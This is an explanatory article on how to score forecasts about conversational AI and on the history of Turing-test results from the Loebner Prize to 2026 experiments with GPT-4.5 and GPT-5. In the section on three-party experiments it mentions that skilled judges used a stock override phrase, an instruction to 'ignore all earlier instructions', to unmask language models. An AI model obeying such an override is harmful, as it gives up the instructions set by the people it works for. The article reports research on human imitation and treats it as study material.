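# How accurate have predictions about conversational AI been?

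## How can a prediction about machine conversation be scored?

Conversational AI is software that exchanges messages with people in ordinary language. Since 1950, people have tried to predict when it would hold a conversation as a person does. Computer scientists made predictions in papers and speeches, two entrepreneurs made a bet, and surveys and online forecasting platforms have since collected many more predictions. Some forecasters named a year, some gave a probability, and some said it would never happen.

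To score a prediction about machine conversation, one needs a milestone (a stated achievement that determines whether the forecast is true or false) and a rule for comparing the forecast with the outcome. The usual milestone has been the Turing test.

### The Turing test

The test goes back to the British mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with what he called the imitation game. A judge in a separate room exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman, known to the judge only as X and Y. The man tries to mislead the judge about which is which, and the woman tries to help the judge. Turing then asked whether the judge would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

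In the three-party test, the form that later became standard, the judge talks to a human and a machine at the same time and tries to pick out the human. Researchers still run it. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes a 2026 study in which machines passed. Judges had a split screen with one hidden partner on each side and decided after five minutes, or fifteen in a repeat of the experiment.

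Turing described a simpler version, the two-party test, in 1952. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, each juror questions one hidden player, who may be a human or a machine, and gives a verdict on that player alone. Turing recognized that jurors afraid of being fooled might call every player a machine without thinking about it. A judge in the three-party test cannot do this, because they must choose one of the two partners as the human.

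The meaning of a pass rate, the share of games in which the judge takes the machine for the human, depends on whether the test has two or three parties. In a three-party test, blind guessing gives a pass rate of 50%. A two-party test has no fixed baseline, so a pass rate of 40% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same judges believed the real humans.

Forecasters settled on this game in large part because it is precise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, Turing thought the question of whether machines can think was too meaningless to discuss, while the question of whether a computer can do well in the game allows precise discussion. Anyone can also score the game by running it with several judges and counting the correct identifications, as Turing suggested. It tests a wide range of abilities, with sample questions that ask for a sonnet,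 a sum and a chess move, and the typed messages keep looks and voice from affecting the result. A machine does well by resembling a person, mistakes included, and the sample answer to the sum arrives after half a minute and is wrong by a hundred. Turing also attached a dated forecast to the game, which later forecasters could repeat or dispute.

### Calibration and the Brier score

The usual method for scoring probabilities comes from weather forecasting. It starts with calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 70% chance, about seventy of them should happen. A forecaster is overconfident if their probabilities are more extreme than the outcomes justify, and underconfident if they are not extreme enough.

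*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) compared the probabilities given in 85 rain forecasts with how often it rained. When the forecast chance of rain was 80% or more, it rained only about half the time. The forecasts were still informative, because it rained even less often when the forecast chance was lower, but the forecaster needed to adjust the probabilities.

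Good calibration is not enough, though. Where it rains on three days in ten, somebody who announces 30% every morning has perfect calibration and is no help to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a single score that would also reward telling the wet days from the dry ones. In its common modern form, the Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

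Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better: 0 is perfect, and 1 means complete certainty and complete error every time. (Brier's original version adds the gap for "rain" to the gap for "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives exactly double the modern figure.)

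Take a forecaster who gave three milestones probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 of arriving by a deadline. Only the middle one arrived.

| Stated probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.16 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |

The squared gaps add up to 1.01, an average of 0.34 per question. Someone who knew nothing and said 50% each time would have scored 0.25, and lower is better. The forecaster leaned the right way on two of the three questions but still scored worse, because the one confident miss accounted for four fifths of the total.

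That harshness encourages forecasters to report what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance. She can expect a score of 0.21 if she says 70%, and a worse score of 0.30 if she says 100%. More generally, if she believes the chance is q and announces p, her expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q. Brier remarked that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to back them will soon find that he fools nobody but himself.

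A Brier score of 0.25, which a forecaster gets by always answering 50%, is a convenient benchmark but often an easy one to beat. If only one in ten milestones arrives by its deadline, a person who answers 10% every time scores 0.09 without knowing anything about any particular milestone. A good score may therefore reflect easy questions, and comparing two forecasters is only fair if they answered the same ones.

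### Too sure, or too early?

People tend to call any failed prediction about AI "overconfident", but even psychologists use the word in several senses. Moore and Healy's *The Trouble With Overconfidence* distinguishes overrating one's own performance, ranking oneself too high against others, and overprecision, which is excessive certainty that one's beliefs are accurate. Overprecision is the sense that matters for predicted dates. Moore and Healy describe it as a probability distribution that is too narrow, regardless of where its middle lies. It is also very common. When experimenters ask people for ranges that they are 90% sure contain the right answer, the ranges contain it less than half the time.

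Two invented forecasters, Ruth and Martin, each predict the dates of ten milestones. For each milestone, they give a best guess and a range that they are 90% sure the date will fall within.

Ruth's best guesses miss by about three years, with no overall bias toward early or late dates. But she is too sure of them, because her ranges reach only one year either side of the guess and only two of the ten contain the actual date. Martin's best guesses are about ten years too late, but he is about as sure as he ought to be, since his ranges reach fifteen years either side and nine of the ten contain the date. Calling both of them "wrong" would hide that they need different corrections. Ruth should widen her ranges and keep her best guesses, while Martin should make his guesses earlier and keep the width of his ranges.

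Ruth's fault has a plausible cause. Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023), in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, asked people to spread probabilities over everyday quantities, such as commuting times, for which the true distribution is on record. People's spreads roughly matched the true ones, but they made no allowance for their uncertainty about where the distribution was centred, even though they were aware of it. A forecaster of machine conversation could make the same mistake by allowing for the ordinary delays of a research programme but not for the possibility that the whole programme may be the wrong one.

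It takes a series of forecasts to show that someone is overconfident. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives ten independent 90% ranges will miss with two or more of them about a quarter of the time. Ruth's eight misses are much harder to explain by chance.

### Dates, ranges and probabilities

How much of a prediction can be checked depends on what the forecaster wrote down. If the forecaster gave only a date, it can be scored only by its signed error, which is the forecast year minus the actual year. For something that happened in 2022, a forecast of 2010 has an error of −12 years, which is too early, and a forecast of 2030 has an error of +8 years, which is too late. The average signed error shows whether forecasts tend to be too early or too late, but it can make them look more accurate than they were, since a forecast twenty years early and another twenty years late average to zero.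 Averaging the sizes of the errors, ignoring the sign, avoids this problem.

When a forecast gives only a date, readers can't tell how sure the forecaster was. "By 2000" might mean that 2000 was the forecaster's best guess, that the odds of success by then were even, or that the forecaster was certain of success by then. Anyone who calls such a forecast overconfident has to infer the probability, usually from the forecaster's tone.

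One can score predictions given as date ranges by counting how often the ranges contain the outcome and comparing that share with the stated confidence. The width of the range also matters, because a range from 1950 to 2150 will contain nearly any outcome but is too wide to plan around.

A forecast that gives the probability of an event by a deadline can be graded with a Brier score, but the score treats a near miss like any other miss. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an event that is forecast with high probability to happen by 7 July 2020 and happens on 14 July. At 90%, that forecast gets a penalty of 0.81, the same as if the event had never happened, although most people would say the forecaster came close. The remedy is to ask for probabilities at several dates and fit a curve through them, so that every date has its own probability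 and one week makes little difference to the score.

Even then, the way a question is asked affects the answer. Zhang and colleagues surveyed AI researchers about when machines would be able to do nearly all paid work. They asked some for the probability after a given number of years, and others for the number of years until a given probability. Those asked for a number of years gave timelines 57% shorter. Two surveys can therefore produce dates several years apart even if nobody has changed their mind.

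### Four obstacles

The arithmetic of scoring is easy, but open forecasts bias the record. These are forecasts whose deadline has not passed and whose event nobody has yet ruled to have happened. Until a milestone arrives, a forecast's date can be proved too early but not too late. A forecast for 2000 fails when 2000 ends, while a forecast for 2060 stays open. Once the milestone arrives, all the remaining dates can be scored, including those that were too late. Scoring the forecasts just before then would have shown many that were too early and none that were too late. A forecast of "never" fails if the milestone arrives, but there is no date at which it can be confirmed.

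Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that no forecaster has a track record on artificial general intelligence (roughly, a machine that can do most economically valuable work as well as people), since it has not happened. Predictions about conversation are easier to score because many of its milestones have been reached. But Sarma and colleagues also warn that good calibration on short-range, clearly worded questions may not carry over to long-range, fuzzy ones, so success with the closed forecasts is limited evidence about the open ones.

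Vague wording makes a prediction hard to score. A forecast needs resolution criteria, which are written rules for deciding whether the event has happened, and "a machine will pass the Turing test" has none. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Turing did not specify how long the game should last or how many games should be played. Scholars also disagree about the pass mark. Some use the figure from Turing's forecast, in which the judge is right no more than 70% of the time. Others require the machine to do better than chance, and others compare it with the man in the original game.

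A machine with a pass rate of 40% in a three-party test would pass by the borrowed threshold of 30% but fail against chance, which is 50%. The comparison with the man would be undecided until someone had run that game too. The same evidence could therefore make a forecast true, false or undecided, depending on the standard used, even before any dispute about what the test should demand.

The verdict can also depend on the number of games. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that decent evidence requires a reasonably large number of trials. If the 40% came from thirty games, the usual margin of error would give a range of about 22% to 58%, which includes both pass marks.

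People retell predictions that were absurdly wrong or uncannily right and forget the dull ones. This seriously distorts the record because there are so many predictions to choose from. Zhang and colleagues cite a count, as of 2018, of around 1,300 public predictions, of varying quality, of when human-level AI would arrive. If forecasters had spread 1,300 dates evenly over 65 years, twenty would match the right year by luck and look prescient. Choosing the forecasts before looking at how they turned out protects against this distortion, as long as every question in a tournament, every milestone in a survey, or every dated claim in a book is scored.

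The last obstacle, shared outcomes, is the easiest to overlook. A list of milestones might include answering open questions in prose, summarising a document, writing a school essay and keeping up a chat on any subject. Forecasts about these are not separate tests of a forecaster, because a large language model, a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict and produce language, can do all of them. When the company OpenAI released one to the public as ChatGPT in November 2022, the release could settle many such forecasts at once.

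Suppose a forecaster gave each of twenty such milestones a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2022, because she saw a one-in-five chance of a breakthrough that would bring them all. She would score 0.04 if the breakthrough didn't happen, which looks very good, and 0.64 if it did, which looks very bad. Yet her judgement would be the same in both cases, and may have been exactly right.

Statisticians have a rough correction for correlated outcomes. If every pair of n outcomes has the same correlation r, their average carries about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent outcomes. Twenty milestones with a correlation between 0.3 and 0.45 are therefore equivalent to about two or three independent ones. Adding more forecasters does not help much either, because a thousand people who misjudge the same breakthrough have still been tested on only one event. Sarma and colleagues observe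 that forecasting communities and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, so they can err in the same direction.

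## When did machines pass as human in conversation?

The date when machines first passed as human ranges from 2014 to "not yet", depending on the test's length, number of parties and pass mark. Programs have competed in public contests since 1991, and since 2023 researchers have tested large language models in experiments with hundreds of games or more.

### The Loebner Prize

Hugh Loebner paid for an annual contest to find the most human-like program. The first was held at Boston's Computer Museum on 8 November 1991 (Shieber, 1994, *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*). The organisers expected every program to fail in an open conversation, so they limited the subject matter. According to the website Gigamonkeys, each program and each hidden person kept to a single topic, such as Burgundy wines or Shakespeare's plays, and ten judges talked with each of them for fourteen minutes. Programmers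 could prepare remarks on their topic, which made the contest far easier than Turing's game, where the judge may ask about anything. The contest dropped the restriction in 1995.

The contest awarded a bronze medal to the best program each year. According to *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2026), a program could win the silver medal and $25,000 by fooling half the judges in a three-party test. The gold medal, worth $100,000, also required a robot body. The contest ran until 2019, and no program won silver or gold.

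Turing's forecast was for about the year 2000, so that year's contest matters most here. The Dartmouth's *College hosts computer IQ contest* (2000) describes six programs and four people, who each talked with the judges for about 15 minutes. The judges correctly told programs from people 91% of the time after five minutes and 93% after fifteen. Some of their mistakes were about the people, since three of the four struck at least one judge as a computer. Even if every mistake at five minutes had been about a program, the programs would have passed only about 15% of the time. One question that exposed the programs was what the letter M looks like upside down.

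The 2001 contest, at London's Science Museum, went no better. The International Herald Tribune (2001) reported that no program won either of the big prizes and that Loebner was disappointed with the overall quality.

It is hard to tell whether the programs improved over the next few years, because the format kept changing. In 2003, nine judges spent five minutes with each of ten programs and two people, according to ZDNet's *Bots fail to live up to Turing Test*. Shah's *2008 Loebner Prize* (2009) reports that one of them rated the winning program "probably a human". From 2004 to 2007, the judges talked with a program and a person side by side for more than twenty minutes, and each program played only four games a year. The highest score any judge gave a program fell from 48 in 2004 to 28 in 2006. Shah, who later helped run the contest, attributes the low scores to the harder format. But both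 years used that format, so it can't explain the fall between them, which may have been chance given so few games.

### The near miss of 2008

Huma Shah and Kevin Warwick ran the 2008 contest at the University of Reading. They thought the programs weren't ready for twenty-minute comparisons, so they cut the games to five minutes, the length in Turing's forecast. Thirteen programs competed for six places in the final in a preliminary round with more than a hundred judges aged 8 to 64. IOL's *UK university holds AI test* reported that one of the six, Alice, did not compete in the final because the organisers could not set it up in time.

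The winner, Elbot, fooled three of its twelve judges, or 25%. Smithsonian Magazine's *Man or Computer?* describes this as the closest programs had come to the 30% in Turing's forecast, and Shah and Warwick (2010) confirm in *Testing Turing's five minutes, parallel‐paired imitation game* that no machine in the final reached that figure. Fooling one more judge would have raised Elbot's rate to 33%. With only twelve games, however, its true pass rate could have been anywhere from about 9% to 53%.

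The hidden human participants also affected the result. One judge, a journalist for *The Times*, took both Elbot and the runner-up, Eugene Goostman, for human when comparing them with a woman who was not a native English speaker. In a three-party test, the machine only has to seem more human than the person it is paired with.

These programs still depended heavily on prepared answers. During the preliminary round, one of them invited judges to ask which is larger, an orange or the moon. When a judge asked about a house and a mouse instead, the program answered incorrectly. Four years later, the winning program, Chip Vivant, answered a judge with "I can't deal with that syntactic variant yet."

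### Eugene Goostman passes 30%

In a comment under her account of the 2008 contest, Shah guessed that a program might fool 30% of judges in four or five years if the rules stayed the same. A little over five years later, in June 2014, the University of Reading held a contest at the Royal Society in London for the 60th anniversary of Turing's death. The program Eugene Goostman fooled 33% of the 30 judges in five-minute, three-party games, and the organisers announced that a machine had passed the Turing test.

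The program posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy writing in English, his second language. This persona excused clumsy grammar and gaps in knowledge, and Temtsin and colleagues suspect it made the judges more tolerant. They also object that the organisers treated the figure in Turing's forecast as a pass mark he had set.

Judges still picked out the human in two games out of three, so Goostman met the forecast but did clearly worse than a person would be expected to do. The margin was also only one judge, since the program's pass rate would have been exactly 30% if nine of the 30 judges had chosen it instead of ten.

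### Millions of two-minute chats

In 2023 an online game called Human or Not produced far more data than any of the contests. Each player chatted for two minutes with a hidden partner and then guessed whether it was a person or a bot. The bots were large language models instructed to play various characters. About 1.5 million people had more than 10 million conversations.

*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) reports that players correctly identified their partner as human or bot in 68% of all games, but in only 60% of games against a bot. The bots' pass rate was therefore 40%, well above the 30% mark. Because this was a two-party test, that rate should be compared with how often players judged real people to be human. They must have done so more than 68% of the time, since their accuracy was 68% overall and lower against bots. So players could tell people from bots to a considerable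 extent, even in two minutes.

The game also departed from Turing's rules because the hidden partner also had to guess whether the other side was a person or a bot. As Temtsin and colleagues point out, this gave people a reason to imitate a bot, which a hidden person in Turing's game would never do. Some players may therefore have mistaken people for bots because those people were deliberately deceiving them.

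### GPT-4 in five-minute tests

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, have run the most informative series of experiments. They began with two-party tests of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. In the first experiment, judges thought GPT-4 was human 49.7% of the time with the best prompt, and thought real people were human 66% of the time.

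Jones and Bergen preregistered their second experiment, filing their hypotheses and method before collecting the data. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025), judges had five minutes to talk with one hidden partner. They judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, compared with 67% for real people and 22% for ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

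The title of that paper is too strong. Judges did no better than chance at identifying GPT-4 as a machine, but they called it human less often than they called people human, so they could still tell the two apart somewhat. GPT-4 passed if the threshold is being called human 30% or 50% of the time, but failed if it had to match the rate for people.

In a repeat of the experiment with undergraduates, GPT-4o, a newer model, passed 77% of the time. That is higher than the 67% for people in the first group, though the judges were different.

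Both models needed a persona prompt, which instructed them to play someone young and "kind of sassy" who knew little, didn't mind admitting it, and was bad at maths. Temtsin and colleagues compare this persona with Goostman's teenage boy. A judge would not expect either character to know much. The modesty also helps a language model in another way, because a partner who knows everything about every subject is obviously not a person.

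### The three-party experiments

Jones and Bergen expected the three-party test to be harder for machines because the judge can compare the machine with a real person instead of with a mental picture of how people talk. They posted their results at the end of March 2025, and the paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on 19 May 2026.

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight games, four as the judge and four as the hidden human. The judge sent the first message in both conversations and had five minutes in total. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained, with a median of eight messages each.

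The main models tested were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. In some games, each had a persona prompt, which described an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. In others, each had a minimal prompt, which contained recent news and instructions to take part in a Turing test and convince the judge it was human. ELIZA and GPT-4o served as baselines, and GPT-4o had only the minimal prompt.

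| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, minimal prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Blind guessing would also give a pass rate of 50%, so the study included ELIZA to check that the judges were paying attention. They identified it as the machine about three times in four, which shows they could spot a weak one. Inattention does not easily explain GPT-4.5's result either, because the judges took it for the human nearly three times in four, well above the 50% expected from guessing. They noticed a difference between the machine and the person but drew the wrong conclusion about which was which.

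LLaMa's result is weaker because its pass rate was above 50% on Prolific but slightly below 50% among undergraduates, where the difference from 50% was not statistically significant. Undergraduates did better than Prolific participants against every machine, possibly because they shared a campus with the hidden humans and could ask about local matters such as where to eat lunch.

Without the persona, neither model passed reliably. Jones and Bergen don't think this undermines the result, because every program needs instructions, including ELIZA, and a language model with no prompt would fail simply because it would admit to being an AI. But the minimal prompt did tell the models their goal, and they still could not work out how to achieve it. In a statement from UC San Diego, Bergen suggests that the models can appear human-like but are not as good at figuring out what that would take. A forecaster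 who had in mind a machine that would pass without coaching could fairly say that neither model had done so.

Jones and Bergen first tried five prompts and seven models and kept the best. They then tested these in new games with new participants, so a lucky result in the trial round could not have carried over.

The judges made small talk about daily life or work in 61% of games and tested knowledge and reasoning in only 12%. The most accurate judges typed something bizarre or tried a standard trick for disrupting language models, such as an instruction to ignore all earlier instructions. It is not clear whether these methods worked or better judges happened to use them. People who knew more about language models, or who used chatbots more often, were no more accurate than anyone else. The experiment did not include specialists in AI or psychology, and the judges got no practice with feedback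 and no reward for a correct answer, so the results do not show how the models would have done against more expert and more motivated judges.

### Fifteen minutes instead of five

Five minutes split between two conversations leaves little time for questions. The 2026 version of the paper adds an experiment in which every game lasted exactly 15 minutes. In it, 205 participants from Prolific played 396 games, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen used GPT-5 instead.

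With the persona prompt, GPT-5 passed in 59% of 150 games and LLaMa in 56% of 151. ELIZA's pass rate fell to 17%. Judges again did no better than chance at telling the two language models from people. GPT-5 was more convincing than the human participants, but the difference was of borderline statistical significance.

There is only weak evidence that the extra time helped the judges. LLaMa's pass rate fell from 65% to 56% in the longer games, with the same model, persona and source of judges, but a gap of that size would arise by chance roughly one time in nine. In the five-minute games, judges were also more accurate against LLaMa when the conversation went on for longer. GPT-5's 59% is well below the 76% that GPT-4.5 achieved with Prolific judges, but both the model and the length changed between the experiments, so either could explain the difference. Longer tests may well be harder for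 machines, but with 15 minutes the judges still did no better than guessing.

### The Canterbury experiment

Temtsin and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in August 2026. They wanted to follow Turing's 1950 instructions more closely than anyone had before. Turing set no time limit, so their judges could talk for as long as they liked. They also ran his original man-and-woman game to find out how often people fool the judge.

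Temtsin and colleagues put the judge and the hidden human in separate rooms. Each judge used a different laptop for each conversation and gave a verdict by sticking a "COMPUTER" or "HUMAN" label on each laptop. Everyone played only one game, after a practice session, and people from the computer science and philosophy departments could not play the machine game.

GPT-4-Turbo fooled one judge out of 37. In the man-and-woman game, the men fooled the judge in 21 of 37 games, a pass rate of 57%, which is statistically indistinguishable from 50%. Turing's comparison with the man therefore set much the same standard in practice as a pass mark of 50%.

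A pass rate of 3% is a long way from 56% or 59%. The two experiments differed in several respects.

| | Temtsin and colleagues | Jones and Bergen's longer games |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B |
| Character | A student who writes formally, in up to two sentences, with frequent mistakes | An introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture |
| Length | No limit; 14 minutes on average | Exactly 15 minutes |
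| Judges | Members of one university, in person | Paid participants, online |
| Games with a language model | 37 | 301 |
| Pass rate | 3% | 59% and 56% |

The figures give little support to Temtsin and colleagues' suggestion that short time limits may explain the earlier successes. Their games against the machine lasted 14 minutes on average, about as long as the games in which GPT-5 passed. They also found no significant link between the length of a game and whether the judge was right, although judges made only one mistake in the machine games, too few to reveal much of a link. Freedom to stop may still have helped judges, since they could finish early when certain and carry on when in doubt.

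The model and the prompt are more likely causes. GPT-4-Turbo dates from late 2023, and OpenAI had released GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 by the time the paper appeared. Judges also usually identified the machine in other three-party tests of models from that period, including nine of the ten seven-minute games with ChatGPT-4 that Temtsin and colleagues review. The prompt could have mattered as much, because formal two-sentence answers sound more like a chatbot than slang does. Jones and Bergen's results show that the wrong instructions can halve the pass rate of models much stronger than GPT-4-Turbo.

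The setting probably explains part of the gap. Everyone at Canterbury shared a campus, like the San Diego undergraduates, and LLaMa did 20 points worse with those undergraduates than with strangers online, but the gap is larger than 20 points.

Temtsin and colleagues argue that progress in language models has become incremental and that their result may hold for other models. The GPT-5 result is strong evidence against that for conversations of up to 15 minutes. Nobody has repeated the Canterbury experiment using a recent model with a good persona, so whether one could pass with no time limit remains untested.

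### Reading a conversation or taking part in it

A much larger set of tests shows how much the result depends on whether the judge can ask questions. In *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (2022, since revised and enlarged), Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues had judges read finished conversations and say which speakers were machines. (This is a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who surveyed AI researchers.) In a version with 25,650 tests, judges labelled the machines as human 53% of the time and the people as human 66%. They labelled one chatbot, Blenderbot, as human 67% of the time when it was talking to another machine.

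The same team then ran a live three-party test on a mobile app. Each judge questioned a person and GPT-3.5-Turbo for one to twenty exchanges, then decided which was which. The judges were right every time. They could choose the subject and set traps, whereas the readers saw only conversations on agreed topics, such as sport and films, between speakers who were not trying to catch each other out. A forecast that machines would write dialogue that readers mistake for human came true well before machines could pass as human when questioned.

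By 2026 the team had expanded the study to 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges, but conversation was only one of six tasks, according to Harvard's D3 research institute. The others were captioning images, associating words, naming the main colour of a scene, listing the objects in it, and predicting where a person would look. In the 25,650-test version, simple computer programs were much better than people at telling the machines' answers from human ones, so the answers contained differences that the human judges missed.

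### Imitating one particular person

In an ordinary Turing test the machine may pretend to be anyone, so its developers can choose a character that suits it. Wellyanto and colleagues removed that choice in November 2026 with the Personal Imitation Game, in which the machine has to imitate a specific person and the judge knows that person. All three participants share a chat room for up to ten minutes and discuss a set problem, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, so that the judge can't simply ask personal questions, such as one about a birthday present.

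Researchers built a system to imitate one of their paper's authors, using ten years of that person's messages, and tested it on 20 friends and colleagues. The judges chose the real author over the system in 13 of 20 rounds, so the system's pass rate was 35%. In another ten rounds, a friend took the author's place and tried to imitate them. The judges chose the system over the friend in seven of those rounds.

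Neither result differs significantly from chance, and Wellyanto and colleagues treat both as suggestive only. The true pass rate against the author could be anywhere from about 18%, which would mean that friends usually recognise the real person, to about 57%, which would mean that they can't tell the difference.

### Twenty minutes of good conversation

In 2016, Amazon's Alexa Prize offered a million dollars to a university team whose program could hold a coherent and engaging conversation for 20 minutes through the company's voice assistant. The people talking to the program knew it was a machine, so it could fail by being dull or losing track of the conversation, but not by seeming too knowledgeable to be human.

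The entrants got about halfway to the goal. In 2017 the winning program, from the University of Washington, averaged a little over ten minutes per conversation and was rated 3.17 out of 5. The 2020 winner, from Emory University, was rated higher, at 3.81, but averaged less than eight minutes. Nobody won the million dollars, and the last contest of this kind ended in 2023. Large language models were only then becoming widely available, so the lack of a winner is weak evidence of what later models could have done.

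### Dates for scoring the forecasts

Most of the dates below show when somebody published a successful test, so the ability may be older. For example, Meta released LLaMa-3.1-405B in July 2024, eight months before Jones and Bergen posted its results. A forecast that missed one of these dates by a few months may therefore have been right. "Not yet" means either that machines failed the test or that nobody has run it with a recent model. The last criterion in the table comes from the bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor, whose rules call for two-hour interviews.

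| Criterion | Earliest date met | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Three-party test, five minutes, pass rate above 30% | June 2014 | Eugene Goostman, 33% of 30 judges |
| Two-party test, five minutes, pass rate of 50% in a preregistered experiment | May 2024 | GPT-4 with a persona, 54%; real people, 67% |
| Three-party test, five minutes, pass rate of 50% | March 2025 | GPT-4.5 with a persona, 73% |
| Three-party test, fifteen minutes, pass rate of 50% | May 2026 | GPT-5 with a persona, 59%; LLaMa-3.1-405B, 56% |
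| Three-party test, pass rate of 50% with different groups of judges and no persona prompt | Not yet | LLaMa-3.1-405B, 38%; GPT-4.5, 36% |
| Three-party test with no time limit, fooling judges as often as a man posing as a woman does | Not yet | GPT-4-Turbo, 3%, against 57% for the men; no recent model tested |
| Imitating a specific person to people who know them | Not yet | 7 of 20 rounds, too few to decide |
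| Loebner silver or gold medal | Never; last contest in 2019 | Best result by 2008 was 3 of 12 judges |
| Alexa Prize, 20 minutes of coherent and engaging conversation | Never; last contest in 2023 | Winners averaged about 10 minutes in 2017 and under 8 in 2020 |
| Two-hour interviews under the Kurzweil–Kapor rules | Not yet | Longest successful test above is 15 minutes |

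## Was Turing right about the year 2000?

In his 1950 paper, Turing predicted that in "about fifty years' time" it would be possible to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ to play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. Computers with that much storage existed by 2000, but no program is known to have played that well by then. The first program with a serious claim to have done so came in 2014.

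### The forecast clause by clause

Fifty years from 1950 is 2000, and elsewhere in the paper Turing refers to "the end of the century". The word "about" allows a few years either way. He forecast only that such a program would be possible, so he could have been right even if nobody had written one by 2000. However, the Loebner Prize was offering money for one at the time, and its entrants fell far short.

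The storage figure is in bits because Turing defined storage capacity as the base-two logarithm of the number of states a machine can be in. A billion bits is 125 megabytes.

Turing's "average interrogator" is a layperson, since he said in 1952 that the interrogators "should not be expert about machines" (quoted in Gonçalves, 2024, *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*). An interrogator who guesses in a three-party test is right 50% of the time, and the forecast would hold even if interrogators were right 70% of the time.

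### How the forecast became a pass mark

Turing's own standard for success was whether a machine could fool the judge as often as a man posing as a woman. Jack Copeland, who edited a 2004 collection of Turing's writings, points out that the man-and-woman game is therefore part of the scoring, although many readers treat it as just an introduction. In the Canterbury experiment, men fooled the judge in 57% of games, so a machine with a pass rate of 30% would have fallen well short of them. Turing's 1950 forecast was that machines would be part of the way to meeting his standard by 2000.

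Later writers turned the forecast into a rule for passing the test. In his Turing Award lecture, *What Next?* (1999), the database researcher Jim Gray said that a computer passes if it fools the judge 30% of the time. He also thought that judges of the man-and-woman game were right about 70% of the time in practice, which would make Turing's forecast the same as Turing's standard. Gray gave no evidence for the 70% figure, and the Canterbury judges were right only 43% of the time.

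History of Information's *Alan Turing's Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* also changes the wording, stating that Turing predicted machines would fool "30% of human judges". The share of judges fooled is the same as the share of games the machine wins only if each judge plays it once. If each judge plays four times, a machine that wins one game in ten will fool about 34% of the judges at least once.

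Gonçalves objects to treating the 30% figure as any kind of threshold. He reads the imitation game as a thought experiment whose conditions Turing kept changing, and the figure as a round number that loosely describes a future culture in which people talk of thinking machines without fuss. Turing's friend Robin Gandy recalled that Turing giggled as he read parts of the paper aloud, and thought Turing had written it more as propaganda than as philosophy.

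But Turing also wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his view would come from "waiting for the end of the century and then doing the experiment described". Gonçalves reads this passage as a call for research, which it is, but it also describes a way to test the forecast. Someone can use a forecast to persuade people and still mean it, so it is fair to judge this one by whether it came true.

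Gonçalves also argues that nobody has ever run a genuine Turing test, because Turing expected the machine to learn its human weaknesses, whereas programmers have prepared their machines for the game. In a 1951 lecture, Turing did call it "a gross form of cheating" to arrange a machine's experiences so that it grew into an intended form. But he was more permissive elsewhere. In the 1950 paper, the machine deliberately makes arithmetic mistakes to confuse the interrogator, and IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* quotes him in 1952 allowing it "all sorts of tricks so as to appear more man-like". That would permit a persona like Eugene Goostman's, a Ukrainian boy.

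### Storage for half an encyclopaedia

Turing gave his reasons for the storage figure in the paper's last section. Estimates of the brain's capacity ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits. He leaned toward the low end and thought most of it held visual impressions, with only a very small fraction used for the higher kinds of thinking. He therefore said he would be surprised if the game needed more than 10⁹ bits, "at any rate against a blind man". For comparison, he put the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10⁹ bits.

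The Manchester computer Turing worked with held about 165,000 bits, so his forecast required storage to grow about 6,000-fold in fifty years, doubling every four years. He thought 10⁷ bits was already practicable, which left only a 100-fold increase. He did not think computers needed to be faster, since their parts already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells.

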